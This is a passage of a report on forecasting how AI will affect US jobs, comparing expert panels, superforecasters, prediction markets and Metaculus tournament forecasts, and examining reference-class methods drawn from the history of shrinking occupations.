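The question closest to the labor market is what share of US work hours generative AI will assist. The median expert expects 18% in 2030, and the median member of the public expects 10%, the same as the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues. Most panelists expected 4% by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

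The panelists' forecast also looks too low, but they started from a figure that has since been revised. The Institute had shown them a 2024 share of 2%, from an early draft of a paper by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, and they forecast that it would double to 4%. The revised paper gives a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. If that figure is comparable with the later one of 5.7%, the share rose by about 39%, and the panelists underestimated how much people already used AI and overestimated how quickly use would grow.

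The next round of forecasts should be easier to judge because Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, have repeated their nationally representative survey every quarter since 2024. Starting from 5.7%, the share would have to grow by about 26% a year to reach 18% at the end of 2030, or by about 12% a year to reach 10%.

LEAP has also asked about jobs. The median expert expects white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the past trend continued. That would leave about 4.5% fewer white-collar jobs than the trend implies, a real shortfall but far smaller than the high-displacement camp forecasts.

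### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a LEAP panelist and co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. He used his own published predictions, LEAP's forecasts, a survey of AI researchers, statements by company leaders and *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development within about two years.

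Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that whatever a leader said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

The table gives the main numbers, some of which come from the Institute's own reports. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of hard programming problems. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures a "time horizon", which here means the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time. Task length is the number of hours the work would take a skilled person.

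| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath score, 2030 | 75% (median expert), 50% (public) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, 2026 | 14% (median expert) | At least 33% by December 2025 |
| METR time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
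| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualized revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's annualized revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel but still gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of that kind by the end of 2027.

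Todd's scoring is biased toward finding that people underestimated AI progress. Several of the forecasts were for the end of 2026, and he judged them in October. A record test score can't fall, so a forecast below it is already wrong, but nobody can call a forecast too high until the deadline passes. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies looked too high but doesn't yet count as a miss. He also mostly compares people's central forecasts with outcomes, which shows the direction of their errors but not their calibration. Still, the bias can't explain errors as large as 32% against 94%.

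Forecasters in a survey by the website AI Digest did much better on the benchmarks. The survey asked 421 people, most of them junior and working in or near AI, to forecast AI's scores for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. They were almost exactly right about a test of machine learning research, but they overestimated the score on one coding test and underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test by 20 points. Half of them expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and their forecasts were no more accurate than those of people who expected this later.

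*AI 2027*, by contrast, overestimated the pace of technological progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. In July they raised that to about 75%. Todd puts it at 70 to 90%, which makes the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts he examined.

Superforecasters have since changed their minds more than the experts have. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares how both groups rated AI's importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap roughly halved. The median superforecaster now expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably in 2028, two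 years before the median expert does. Giving superforecasters less weight because of the 2022 tournament would therefore penalize them for opinions that many of them no longer hold.

### Dated predictions about work

The website AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five of its 11 and counted only one as correct, the Olympiad gold medal. Three of the four misses concerned work:

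- **Radiologists.** Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had predicted that AI would overtake radiologists by 2021, and said hospitals should stop training them. Hospitals still train and employ them.
- **Programming.** In March 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions* judged this "false in the relevant sense" in September 2025. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so the prediction looks early rather than simply wrong. In any case, it did not concern how many programmers would have jobs.
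- **AI agents.** Sam Altman had said that AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025. He named no data source, and a lenient judge could point to the programmers who were already using coding agents by the end of that year.

The Ledger's one in five is a much worse record than Todd's "slightly too optimistic". The Ledger covers the loudest predictions and gives no credit to one that comes true a year late, whereas Todd measures how late it was. Someone planning a benefit fund for 2030 could tolerate a one-year delay, so Todd's approach suits that person's needs better.

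None of these predictions was about the number of people employed. Most of those that are have yet to fall due.

| Forecast | Falls due |
|---|---|
| Unemployment of 10–20% (Amodei) | Between May 2026 and May 2030 |
| 7% of new hires at the 15 top technology companies have at most a year's experience (about the median LEAP expert's forecast) | End of 2026, then 2030 and 2040 |
| Unemployment not noticeably higher because of AI (Peter McCrory) | July 2027 |
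| AI able to automate most white-collar work (Mustafa Suleyman) | By late 2027 |
| White-collar employment up 2% (median LEAP expert) | 2030 |
| Labor force participation in OECD countries (2022 tournament) | 2030 |
| AI and robots replace all jobs (Elon Musk, agreeing with another user's post) | 2030 |

The hiring forecast will be LEAP's first test on anything close to employment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that the share was 15% in 2019 and 2023. But some panelists attributed their low forecasts to the economy rather than AI, so a correct forecast won't show that they understood the cause.

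So far, the low-displacement camp has been right about total employment. But Todd and most of the forecasters he examined also expected no large effect by now, and he wrote in October 2026 that none had appeared. Because nearly everyone predicted this, it does little to show whose forecasts are better. The clearest mistakes came from a few people in the AI Digest survey who thought job losses would help make AI a leading public worry during 2025. The survey's median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and the result was about 0.6%.

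Economists might also point to their record of forecasting unemployment itself. In a 2026 Indeed Hiring Lab survey, more than 100 US economists broadly agreed that unemployment would stay fairly low in the near term, but they agreed much less about AI. In December 2025, Federal Reserve policymakers expected unemployment to stay near 4.4% through 2026. Such forecasts tend to do well in ordinary years and badly when the economy turns. In December 2019 the median policymaker projected 3.5% for the end of 2020, and the pandemic took it to 6.8%. In December 2022 the median projection for the end of 2023 was 4.6%, but the actual rate was 3.8% because hiring slowed much less than expected. Missing the pandemic was understandable, but a good record in ordinary years is little help in judging whether the extraordinary change predicted by the high-displacement camp is coming.

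### Does accuracy about AI earn weight on jobs?

The case for giving weight to past accuracy about AI progress is that any forecast of AI's effect on jobs depends on what the forecaster thinks AI will be able to do. The median LEAP expert expected a FrontierMath score of 75% in 2030, and AI passed 90% in 2026. A forecast of 2030 employment that assumes the slower progress is out of date, and if it needs changing, it should probably predict more displacement.

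Revenue strengthens the argument because it reflects what customers pay for, not only how models do on tests. The AI Digest forecasters were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone, but they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, nearly half the actual $30.4 billion. Even $100 billion in revenue would be less than 1% of the roughly $15 trillion a year that US employers spend on pay and benefits. A dollar spent on AI may replace several dollars of labor or none, and revenue figures can't show which.

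However, skill in forecasting AI's capabilities has not carried over well to forecasting its effects on society. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay. The essay's technical predictions mostly held up, including chatbots that write out their reasoning and then become agents, but its predictions about propaganda, censorship and a politically divided internet mostly failed. *AI 2027* shows a similar pattern, since China has not merged its AI laboratories by mid-2026 as the scenario described. Nardo argues that extending a trend line works for capabilities but not for politics, the economy or culture. Employment may be easier to forecast than politics because it has long statistical series, but nobody has a trend line for how employers respond to AI this capable.

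The 2022 tournament tested forecasts more formally, though not on jobs. Forecasters' short-run accuracy over 2022–2025 had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks, so the most accurate were about as worried as the least accurate. Karger and colleagues found that economists disagree about jobs mainly because they expect different economic effects from the same AI.

The questions that resolve soonest do not test those beliefs. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment*, a blog post about what central banks should watch, argues that the usual labor statistics will probably not show early on whether AI progress is slow or rapid. The share of work hours that AI assists would show the difference much better. A panel could therefore learn within a few years whose forecasts about AI were right without having any evidence on whose job forecasts were.

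A forecaster's record on AI could still matter for one part of a forecast. Suppose an AI researcher with an excellent record puts the chance of rapid progress at 60%, and the chance of unemployment above 10% at 30% if that progress happens. An economist puts these chances at 10% and 5%. Both put the chance of such unemployment at 1% without rapid progress. The table shows the overall chance of unemployment above 10%, depending on whose estimates one uses.

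| Beliefs about the economy | With the economist's 10% chance of rapid progress | With the researcher's 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| The economist's | 1.4% | 3.4% |
| Equal weight to both | 2.7% | 10.9% |
| The researcher's | 3.9% | 18.4% |

The researcher's record is a reason to use the right-hand column but not to move down the table, because the resolved questions have not tested anyone's beliefs about how employers and workers would respond. The state should buy its $1 million credit line if the chance is above 5%, so the record changes its decision in the lower two rows. If the state trusts the economist's view of the economy, it should not buy the credit line even if the researcher is completely right about AI.

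## What do prediction markets and forecasting tournaments say about AI and jobs?

A bet on the unemployment rate tests a person's beliefs about AI and the economy together, which a record of forecasting AI progress does not. Anyone can make such forecasts on prediction markets and in forecasting tournaments. In late May 2026, traders on Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, put the chance of unemployment passing 10% before 2030 at about 35%. In December 2026, the median forecast on the forecasting website Metaculus was that US employment would be 2.2% lower in 2035 than in 2025. But very little money was bet on the Kalshi question, and only 61 people contributed to the Metaculus forecast.

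### How a price becomes a probability

A prediction market contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone who thinks the event has a 40% chance should buy at any price below 40 cents and sell at any price above it. If the price is 40 cents, one trader pays 40 cents for "Yes", another who disagrees pays 60 cents for "No", and the exchange holds the dollar until it can pay the winner. When many people with different information trade, the price should settle near the probability that their combined knowledge supports.

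Contracts with different thresholds together give a probability distribution. Octagon AI, which publishes analyses of prediction markets, listed prices for Kalshi contracts that pay if the official unemployment rate goes above a threshold in any month up to January 2030. The last trades were at 52 cents for "above 9%" and 35 cents for "above 10%", which implies a 17% chance that the rate will peak above 9% but no higher than 10%.

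| Highest unemployment rate before 2030 | Implied chance, late May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Up to 5% | 18% |
| 5–6% | 2% |
| 6–7% | 12% |
| 7–8% | 5% |
| 8–9% | 11% |
| 9–10% | 17% |
| 10–12% | 12% |
| 12–15% | 4% |
| 15–20% | 9% |
| Above 20% | 10% |

Hardly anyone would personally forecast only a 2% chance of a peak between 5% and 6%, the mildest rise on the list, and a 17% chance of a peak between 9% and 10%. Thin trading probably explains these odds, since each price is just the last one someone paid. On its busiest day, the "above 5%" contract traded only 165 times, for a total payout of at most $165. Traders Union's *Kalshi traders price higher U.S. unemployment risk* gives prices from about the same time that differ from these by three to seven points, such as 47% for "above 9%".

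These are also the chances that unemployment reaches a given level in at least one month. A short spike like the one in April 2020, when the rate reached 14.8%, would be enough, so the price should be higher than the chance of 10% unemployment in a particular month such as May 2030.

### Why prices for distant events can mislead

A contract with a 20% chance of paying $1 in nine years is worth 0.2/1.04⁹, or about 14 cents, to someone who can earn 4% a year elsewhere. Betting against the event also ties up money, so the price won't necessarily be too low. A "No" contract is worth 0.8/1.04⁹, or about 56 cents, to the same person, so they would buy one only if "Yes" cost 44 cents or more. At any price between 14 and 44 cents, people who believe the chance is 20% have no reason to trade, and nothing pushes the price toward 20 cents.

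Kalshi's contracts on unemployment before 2030 had a similar problem on a smaller scale. In late May 2026, a bet that the rate would pass 10% cost 41 cents and a bet that it would not cost 66 cents. With 3.6 years to wait and 4% interest, anyone who put the chance between 24% and 47% would have done better to keep their money in the bank. An exchange can remove most of this problem by paying interest on the money it holds, which would shrink the range here to between 34% and 41%.

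Having to wait for a payout also lets inconsistent prices persist. In February 2026, Kalshi traders gave a 37% chance to unemployment *above* 5.0% at some point that year, while traders on Polymarket, another exchange, gave 33% to unemployment of *at least* 5.0%, according to *AI Employment Futures*, a website that collects such prices. The second event includes the first, so it can't be less likely. A trader could have bought "Yes" on Polymarket for 33 cents and "No" on Kalshi for 63 cents, spending 96 cents to collect at least $1. But the gain would have been only about 4% before fees, after an 11-month wait.

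Traders may also value money differently in a world of mass unemployment. Suppose a trader thinks the event has probability *q* and that a dollar will be worth *m* times as much to them if it happens. They will be indifferent to buying or selling at a price of

*qm*/(*qm* + 1 − *q*)

A trader who sees a 20% chance that AI will replace workers, and who fears losing a job, might value a dollar twice as much if that happens. This trader would pay up to 33 cents for a contract that pays $1 if AI replaces workers. Another trader who sees the same 20% chance but owns AI company shares, and expects to be rich if AI replaces workers, might value a dollar half as much in that case and would pay only up to 11 cents.

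By this formula, a true chance of 5% would produce Kalshi's 35-cent price only if traders valued a dollar ten times as much during mass unemployment as otherwise, which seems far-fetched. If 35% is much too high, thin trading is a better explanation. Someone who put the chance at 5% could have bet against the event at 66 cents and expected a return of about 11% a year. But on 165 contracts, the expected profit would have been $48, too little to justify studying the labor market.

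Finally, traders can be right about the economy and still lose because of a contract's wording. Torres (2026), in *Thursday Claims with ForecastEx and Kalshi*, points out that one exchange pays on jobless claims "above" a number and another on "at least" that number. Unemployment contracts can differ in the same way. The October 2009 peak of exactly 10.0% would have paid on Polymarket's "at least 10.0%" contract but not on Kalshi's "above 10%". Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, thinks the exchanges have handled most disputed cases as well as they could. Disputes should be rare when a contract depends on one published number.

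### The live contracts

Traders can bet on unemployment, layoffs and economic crises, but few of the contracts mention AI. One that did was a bet on whether AI would be the top reason for US job cuts in May 2026. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas settles that question by counting the reasons employers give, and an employer may prefer to blame AI rather than falling sales.

The busiest market is about technology layoffs. Finance Magnates' *A Tech Layoff 'Fear Gauge'* reports that traders had bet more than $30 million on whether layoffs in the information sector would be higher in 2026 than in 2025, when there were 447,000. According to Kalshi, only $937,174 had been traded by early March. Layoffs can rise without reducing employment if companies hire as many people as they dismiss, and the contract counts layoffs regardless of their cause.

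Another popular contract is based on the "Citrini scenario", a gloomy account by the firm Citrini Research of how AI could cause a financial crisis. It pays if at least three of five things happen by July 2028:

- unemployment goes above 10%
- the S&P 500 share index falls by more than 30%
- house prices fall by more than 10% in a year in at least one of six large cities
- workers' share of national income falls below 50%
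- consumer prices are lower than a year earlier

Kalshi reported that the price had risen from about 10 cents to over 30. A similar contract issued in 2007 would have paid out in 2009, because share prices, house prices and consumer prices fell far enough for reasons unrelated to AI. The Kalshi contract could also pay out while unemployment stayed below 10%.

The table adds two unemployment markets for 2026 and a contract on productivity. The trading volumes for the unemployment markets come from Kalshi and Accrue's *How high will US unemployment go in 2026*, and the Polymarket price comes from Accrue's *Will US unemployment reach at least 10.0% in 2026*. EconoTimes' *Kalshi Gives 60% Odds to U.S. Productivity Growth Above 2% a Year* (2026) reports the productivity contract. Manifold uses play money.

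| Event | Market | Date of price | Chance | Traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment above 5% during 2026 | Kalshi | March 2026 | 51% | $392,404, all thresholds |
| Unemployment of at least 5.0% during 2026 | Polymarket | 2026 | 30.5% | $416,000, all thresholds |
| Unemployment above 10% before 2030 | Kalshi | Late May 2026 | 35% | Very little |
| Three of the five Citrini conditions by July 2028 | Kalshi | Early 2026 | 30% | Over $14 million |
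| More tech layoffs in 2026 than in 2025 | Kalshi | Spring 2026 | 83% | Over $30 million |
| AI the top stated reason for job cuts in May | Kalshi | Late May 2026 | 78% | Not given |
| Productivity growth above 2% a year, 2026–2031 | Kalshi | November 18, 2026 | 60% | Not given |
| Visible AI break in the trend of unemployment or GDP by 2028 | Manifold | February 2026 | 44% | Play money |

Even markets with larger total trading volumes can have little recent trading. When Accrue recorded Polymarket's $416,000 total, only $163 of it came from the previous 24 hours.

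The 2026 unemployment contracts will provide an early test. In March, traders gave even odds that the rate would pass 5% during the year, but it was 4.2% in the summer, according to Interactive Brokers. The price of a contract on a 2026 recession had fallen almost to zero by November 8, as 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reported in *Kalshi's recession odds hit a record low*. The March odds therefore look too high, though December's rate will not come out until January 2027, and a single miss at even odds is weak evidence about the market's accuracy.

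### How accurate economic markets have been

The best evidence comes from *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper that turns Kalshi prices since 2022 into daily probability distributions and compares them with other forecasts. On the day of each unemployment release, the median of the Kalshi distribution missed the published rate by an average of 0.107 percentage points, about the same as the 0.109 points for the consensus of forecasters surveyed by Bloomberg. For consumer price inflation, the Kalshi median was more accurate, with an average error of 0.063 points against 0.081 for the Bloomberg consensus.

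Diercks and colleagues also checked how well calibrated the probabilities were on the day of each release and 28 days before. Calibration was fairly good, except that low unemployment happened slightly more often than the prices implied. They take this as some evidence that prices overstate the odds of high unemployment, as would happen if traders were willing to pay extra for contracts that pay out in bad times.

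This tells us little about 2030. The unemployment forecasts in the study extended at most 50 days ahead, and the rate stayed below 5% throughout the period. Diercks and colleagues warn that the contracts on extreme outcomes, which would matter most to a state worried about 10% unemployment, trade so rarely that their prices can be out of date. To stop those prices from distorting the rest, they build each distribution outward from its most likely value.

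Other researchers are more cautious about market prices in general. An analysis from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a network of economists, found pricing biases and recommended treating prices as useful indicators rather than precise forecasts, according to DeFi Rate's *Federal Reserve Study Finds Kalshi Markets Rival Traditional Economic Forecast Tools*.

### The case for better-funded markets

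In the Empiricrafting newsletter post *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, economists argue that few people have a strong reason to produce detailed forecasts of which occupations will shrink and when. Economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues were paid to answer but lost nothing if they were wrong. To create markets worth trusting, the post proposes that AI companies, other large technology firms and charitable donors fund contracts on employment and wages in particular occupations one, two and five years ahead. A student choosing a degree or an official designing a retraining program could then look up the prices.

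It also proposes contracts on AI capabilities, since comparing the two sets of prices would show how much traders think AI progress will change the labor market. Existing prices are not reliable enough to support a conclusion, but they can illustrate the comparison. In early 2026, Kalshi traders gave OpenAI a 53% chance of achieving artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive work, before 2030. If only such an AI could raise unemployment above 10%, the later 35% price for that level of unemployment would imply about a two-thirds chance of reaching it if the AI is built (0.35/0.53). The true figure would be lower if traders also expect that a recession could raise unemployment that high.

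These markets do not exist yet partly because people trade either to speculate or to insure themselves, and both motives are weak here. Firms have shown little demand for insurance against AI's effects on the labor market, and speculators would have to wait years for their money. Subjects outside the headlines also attract few traders. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* notes this about health and climate. Only about 1.2% of trading is on science and technology, according to *How AI will save prediction markets*. Without traders the price means little, so newcomers have no reason to join.

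A sponsor could break this circle by paying people to post offers to buy and sell. Another way is to run an automated trader that always quotes a price. The economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule sets its prices so that the sponsor knows the worst possible loss in advance. The sponsor chooses an amount *b*, and raising the price from *p₀* to *p₁* costs a trader

*b* × ln[(1 − *p₀*)/(1 − *p₁*)]

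If the market opens at 50%, the sponsor can lose at most *b* × ln 2, which is about $6,900 if *b* is $10,000. Suppose *b* is $10,000, the price is 20%, and a researcher works out that the chance is really 35%. She can buy about 7,670 contracts for $2,080 before the price reaches 35%. They are worth $2,690 on average, so she can expect to gain about $610, less than a week's pay.

To offer her $10,000, the sponsor would need a *b* of about $164,000 and would risk losing about $114,000. Running one such contract for each of the roughly 830 occupations in the official statistics, at each of the three horizons, could cost up to $280 million. The largest technology companies could easily afford that, but starting with a few dozen large occupations would be more sensible.

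The post sets out four conditions for a good contract. Anyone must be able to check the outcome, the data series must last as long as the contract, no trader should be able to move the reported figure, and enough people must care about it. BLS employment figures for a large occupation meet the first three conditions, but they don't show how much of a change is due to AI.

In the replies on Empiricrafting, a trader warned that a few big sponsors with similar views could produce a confident price without adding any information. That objection would apply if most sponsors were AI companies, although outsiders could profit by betting against them.

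### The Metaculus forecasts

The most detailed public forecasts about AI and jobs come from Metaculus's Labor Automation Tournament, which has 93 questions. Since April 2026, Metaculus has published the combined forecasts on its Labor Automation Forecasting Hub. Participants submit a full probability distribution for each question and compete for prizes and leaderboard places without staking money. Metaculus will resolve the questions on occupations using the BLS's annual survey of employers. If the survey's job categories change, Metaculus will convert the data back to the 2025 categories.

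Anyone can take part, but Metaculus also pays five "Pro Forecasters", who must explain their reasoning. It chooses them from its most accurate users with at least 75 scored questions. One expected overall employment to fall by about 11% by 2035. But another expected slow displacement, partly because employment of photographic process workers took five years to halve after 2010, even though digital cameras had made their work nearly obsolete.

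The Metaculus statistics for December 5, 2026 show how uncertain the forecasts are. In the table, the middle half is the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the combined forecast.

| Change in US employment, 2025 to 2035 | Median | Middle half | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | −2.2% | −11.3% to +4.5% | 61 |
| Registered nurses | +11.8% | +1.4% to +28.7% | 56 |
| Physicians | +4.0% | −5.1% to +13.3% | 50 |
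| Construction workers | −0.7% | −16.3% to +11.6% | 48 |
| K-12 teachers | −3.3% | −13.1% to +4.3% | 48 |
| Lawyers and law clerks | −5.2% | −19.0% to +7.8% | 53 |
| Laborers and movers | −6.5% | −22.6% to +6.5% | 49 |
| Services sales representatives | −8.8% | −27.2% to +3.1% | 45 |
| Financial specialists | −9.7% | −26.8% to +3.6% | 48 |
| Software developers | −10.4% | −31.8% to +4.9% | 61 |

With roughly 160 million people employed, the median Metaculus forecast for all jobs implies about 3.6 million fewer jobs by 2035. The official BLS projection of 3.1% growth over 2024–2034 would add about 5 million. The middle half of the Metaculus forecast runs from 18 million fewer jobs to 7 million more, which includes the BLS projection.

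The 2030 forecast is more worrying than its median of −0.9% suggests, because it gives a one in four chance that employment will be at least 6.2% lower than in 2025. If everyone who lost work kept looking for it, a 6.2% drop would raise unemployment to about 10%, the low end of Dario Amodei's forecast.

Metaculus takes a median of the participants' forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones. Like any median, it can hide a minority view completely, as in the two-camp panel that expects 5% or 15% unemployment. Metaculus also reports a measure of disagreement, which partly addresses this problem. The measure, called the earth mover's distance, is the average distance the probability in a forecaster's distribution would have to move to match the combined distribution. For all jobs in 2035, it is about 6.6 percentage points, or 11% of the range the question allows, which is twice the typical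 figure on the site. Participants disagree much less about 2030, for which the distance is about 3.6 points.

The median forecast is that software developers' hourly pay will be 9.7% higher in 2035 than in 2025, even though there will be 10% fewer of them. One explanation is that companies will hire fewer juniors, which would raise the median wage even if nobody got a raise, because juniors are paid the least. The forecasts for new graduates are consistent with this, since the median forecast of their unemployment rate rises from 7.9% in 2027 to 10.5% in 2035.

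The Metaculus percentiles imply about a two-thirds chance that productivity growth will average more than 2% a year from 2025 to 2030. Kalshi's market price in November implied a similar chance, 60%, for 2026 to 2031.

### How much of the fall is due to AI

None of the main questions mentions AI, so a forecast of lower employment could reflect aging or a recession. To separate these causes, Metaculus asked for two forecasts of total employment, one assuming that real GDP growth is positive and the other assuming that scores on AI benchmarks stagnate, which would leave AI at roughly its 2026 abilities.

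| Change in all US jobs, 2025 to 2035 | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | −11.3% | −2.2% | +4.5% | 61 |
| Real GDP growth is positive | −10.0% | −1.2% | +5.2% | 41 |
| AI benchmarks stagnate | −5.2% | +0.7% | +6.0% | 48 |

The median is 2.9 points higher if AI stops improving, which implies that further AI progress would reduce employment by about three points, or nearly 5 million jobs. The effect is much larger in the bad outcomes, since stagnation raises the 25th percentile by 6.2 points but the 75th by only 1.5. In this forecast, AI progress therefore mainly increases the risk of heavy losses, which matters more to a state's benefit fund than a three-point shift in the median.

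The three-point gap may partly reflect differences in who answered each question. At least 13 of the people who forecast total employment did not answer the question about stagnation, and if they were unusually pessimistic, that would explain part of the gap. Metaculus acknowledges this and plans to publish a comparison using only its Pro Forecasters.

A halt in AI progress might also end the boom in data center construction, and the resulting job losses would make stagnation look worse for employment than it would from the lack of AI progress alone. Because the condition assumes that AI stays at its 2026 level, the comparison leaves out any jobs that today's systems will displace as more companies adopt them. Metaculus uses the official projection to represent a future with little or no AI. If the projection represents that future accurately, the total effect would be about five points.

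### From spring to December

The combined forecasts have become milder since the first results.

| Median forecast for 2035 | Spring 2026 | December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All jobs | About −3% | −2.2% |
| Average of software developers, financial specialists and services sales representatives | −17.2% | −9.6% |
| Unemployment among new graduates | 12% | 10.5% |
| Average working week | 34 hours | 36.5 hours |
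| Community college and trade school awards | +26% | +9.6% |

All five forecasts moved toward less change, even though AI was improving faster than most forecasters had expected. Forecasters may have concluded from the steady unemployment rate that employers react slowly. But Metaculus does not keep a fixed panel, so the change could equally be due to skeptics joining later. The hub's main page has also shown a median of −4% for all jobs. With about 60 forecasters, a shift of a point or two in the median is not worth interpreting, but the predicted losses in the three most vulnerable occupations nearly halved, which probably is.

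### What a tournament settled in 2035 can reward now

The tournament has $35,000 in prizes. Metaculus set aside $5,000 for the best comments posted before September 2026, $10,000 for accuracy on questions that close by 2030, to be paid in 2031, and $20,000 for accuracy on questions that close later, to be paid in 2036. One reader of the Empiricrafting post called the total tiny, pointing out that traders had bet $1 million on a single video game match that day.

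If the 61 people who forecast total employment in 2035 shared the long-term prize equally, each would get about $330 in 2036. At 4% interest, that is worth about $220 today, or a little over two hours' pay at the $100 an hour that Karger and colleagues paid their experts. That is too little to pay for researching dozens of occupations, so the forecasts depend on people who enjoy forecasting or care about their reputation, and on the five who receive a fee.

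In the meantime, the tournament can reward good reasoning. Judges for its comment prize scored the quality of each comment's argument, whether or not the forecast later proves correct. The prize gives others explanations to examine, but a well-argued forecast can still be wrong, and judges may favor arguments they already find plausible.

It can also reward accuracy on the questions about 2027, which should resolve by about 2028. Most of these questions will not separate the two camps, since the middle half of the forecast for total employment in 2027 runs from −2.3% to +1.8%. Unemployment among new graduates is a better test, because the middle half of its forecast runs from 6.0% to 10.1% and payroll data already show a gap for young workers.

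Markets can pay for long-range forecasts earlier, because traders can sell before a contract settles. Someone who buys a 2035 contract at 20 cents and sells it at 35 cents in 2028 profits without waiting for the outcome. However, that profit depends on what other traders believe in 2028. A person who is sure of mass unemployment in 2035 but expects most people to doubt it until 2034 has little reason to buy now, so the price would leave out the forecast that a divided panel most needs. Reciprocal scoring discourages the same people because it also rewards them for predicting other people's forecasts.

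## What starting point does the history of occupations give?

The Metaculus forecaster who took photographic process workers as a guide to how slowly AI would displace people was using reference-class forecasting. This method starts with the outcomes of similar past cases, called the reference class, and only then considers the present one. Many reference classes could apply to AI and jobs, and they give very different starting estimates.

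### How the method works

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the idea in the late 1970s, after noticing that people predict from the details of the case in front of them and ignore how similar cases turned out. In 2003, Dan Lovallo and Kahneman gave an example from Kahneman's own work in Israel, where his team estimated that it would need 18 to 30 months to write a school curriculum. When asked about similar teams, one member recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years, and Kahneman's team ended up taking eight.

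The method has four steps:

1. Choose a class of past cases whose outcomes are known.
2. Collect the outcomes of all of them, failures included, to see the whole range and not just the average.
3. Place the present case in that range with a first guess.
4. Move away from the class average only as far as the evidence justifies.

Kahneman and Tversky gave a formula for the last step:

estimate = class average + *r* × (first guess − class average)

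Here *r* is the correlation between guesses of this kind and what later happened. It is 0 if the guesses have no predictive power and 1 if they are perfect. Suppose an expert thinks that bookkeepers' share of US jobs will halve in a decade, and that the average occupation in the class keeps its share. With an *r* of 0.5, about right for official US projections, the estimate becomes a fall of 25%. With an *r* of 0.15, about what Coelli and Borland's test of Frey and Osborne's probabilities implies, it becomes about 8%.

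Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, made the method a routine tool. In 2004 he and a firm of consultants compared the estimated and final costs of finished railways for the British government. They advised planners to add 40% to the estimate for a new line to have an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% to have a four in five chance. The method works for railways because dozens of them are similar enough to compare, whereas a forecaster of AI and jobs first has to decide what to compare AI with.

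### How fast occupations have shrunk

The most obvious class is occupations that lost work to a new technology. *False Alarmism* (Atkinson and Wu, 2017), written for the think tank ITIF, traces US occupations through census records back to 1850. *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2025) follows broad groups of occupations from 1880. The table puts their figures on a yearly scale and adds three other cases, including manufacturing from GlobeSt's *Why AI Won't Automatically Trigger a White Collar Job Collapse* (2026).

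| Workers | Period | Change | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographic process workers | 2010–2015 | −50% | −12.9% |
| Telemarketers | 2008–2018 | −51% | −6.9% |
| Telephone operators | 2000–2015 | −57% | −5.5% |
| Travel agents | 2000–2015 | −50% | −4.5% |
| Data-entry clerks | 2000–2015 | −41% | −3.5% |
| Farm workers, share of all jobs | 1880–1970 | From over 40% to about 3% | −2.8% |
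| Retail sales workers | 2013–2023 | −25% | −2.8% |
| Office and administrative support, share of all jobs | 2012–2022 | −22% | −2.5% |
| Manufacturing workers | 1979–2026 | −35% | −0.9% |

Narrow occupations can shrink very fast. Typists, for example, have almost disappeared since the 1980s. Broad groups have shrunk more slowly. Farming, office support and retail sales all declined by 2 to 3% a year, and the blue-collar share of jobs has fallen by about a fifth each decade since 1970, or 2.2% a year.

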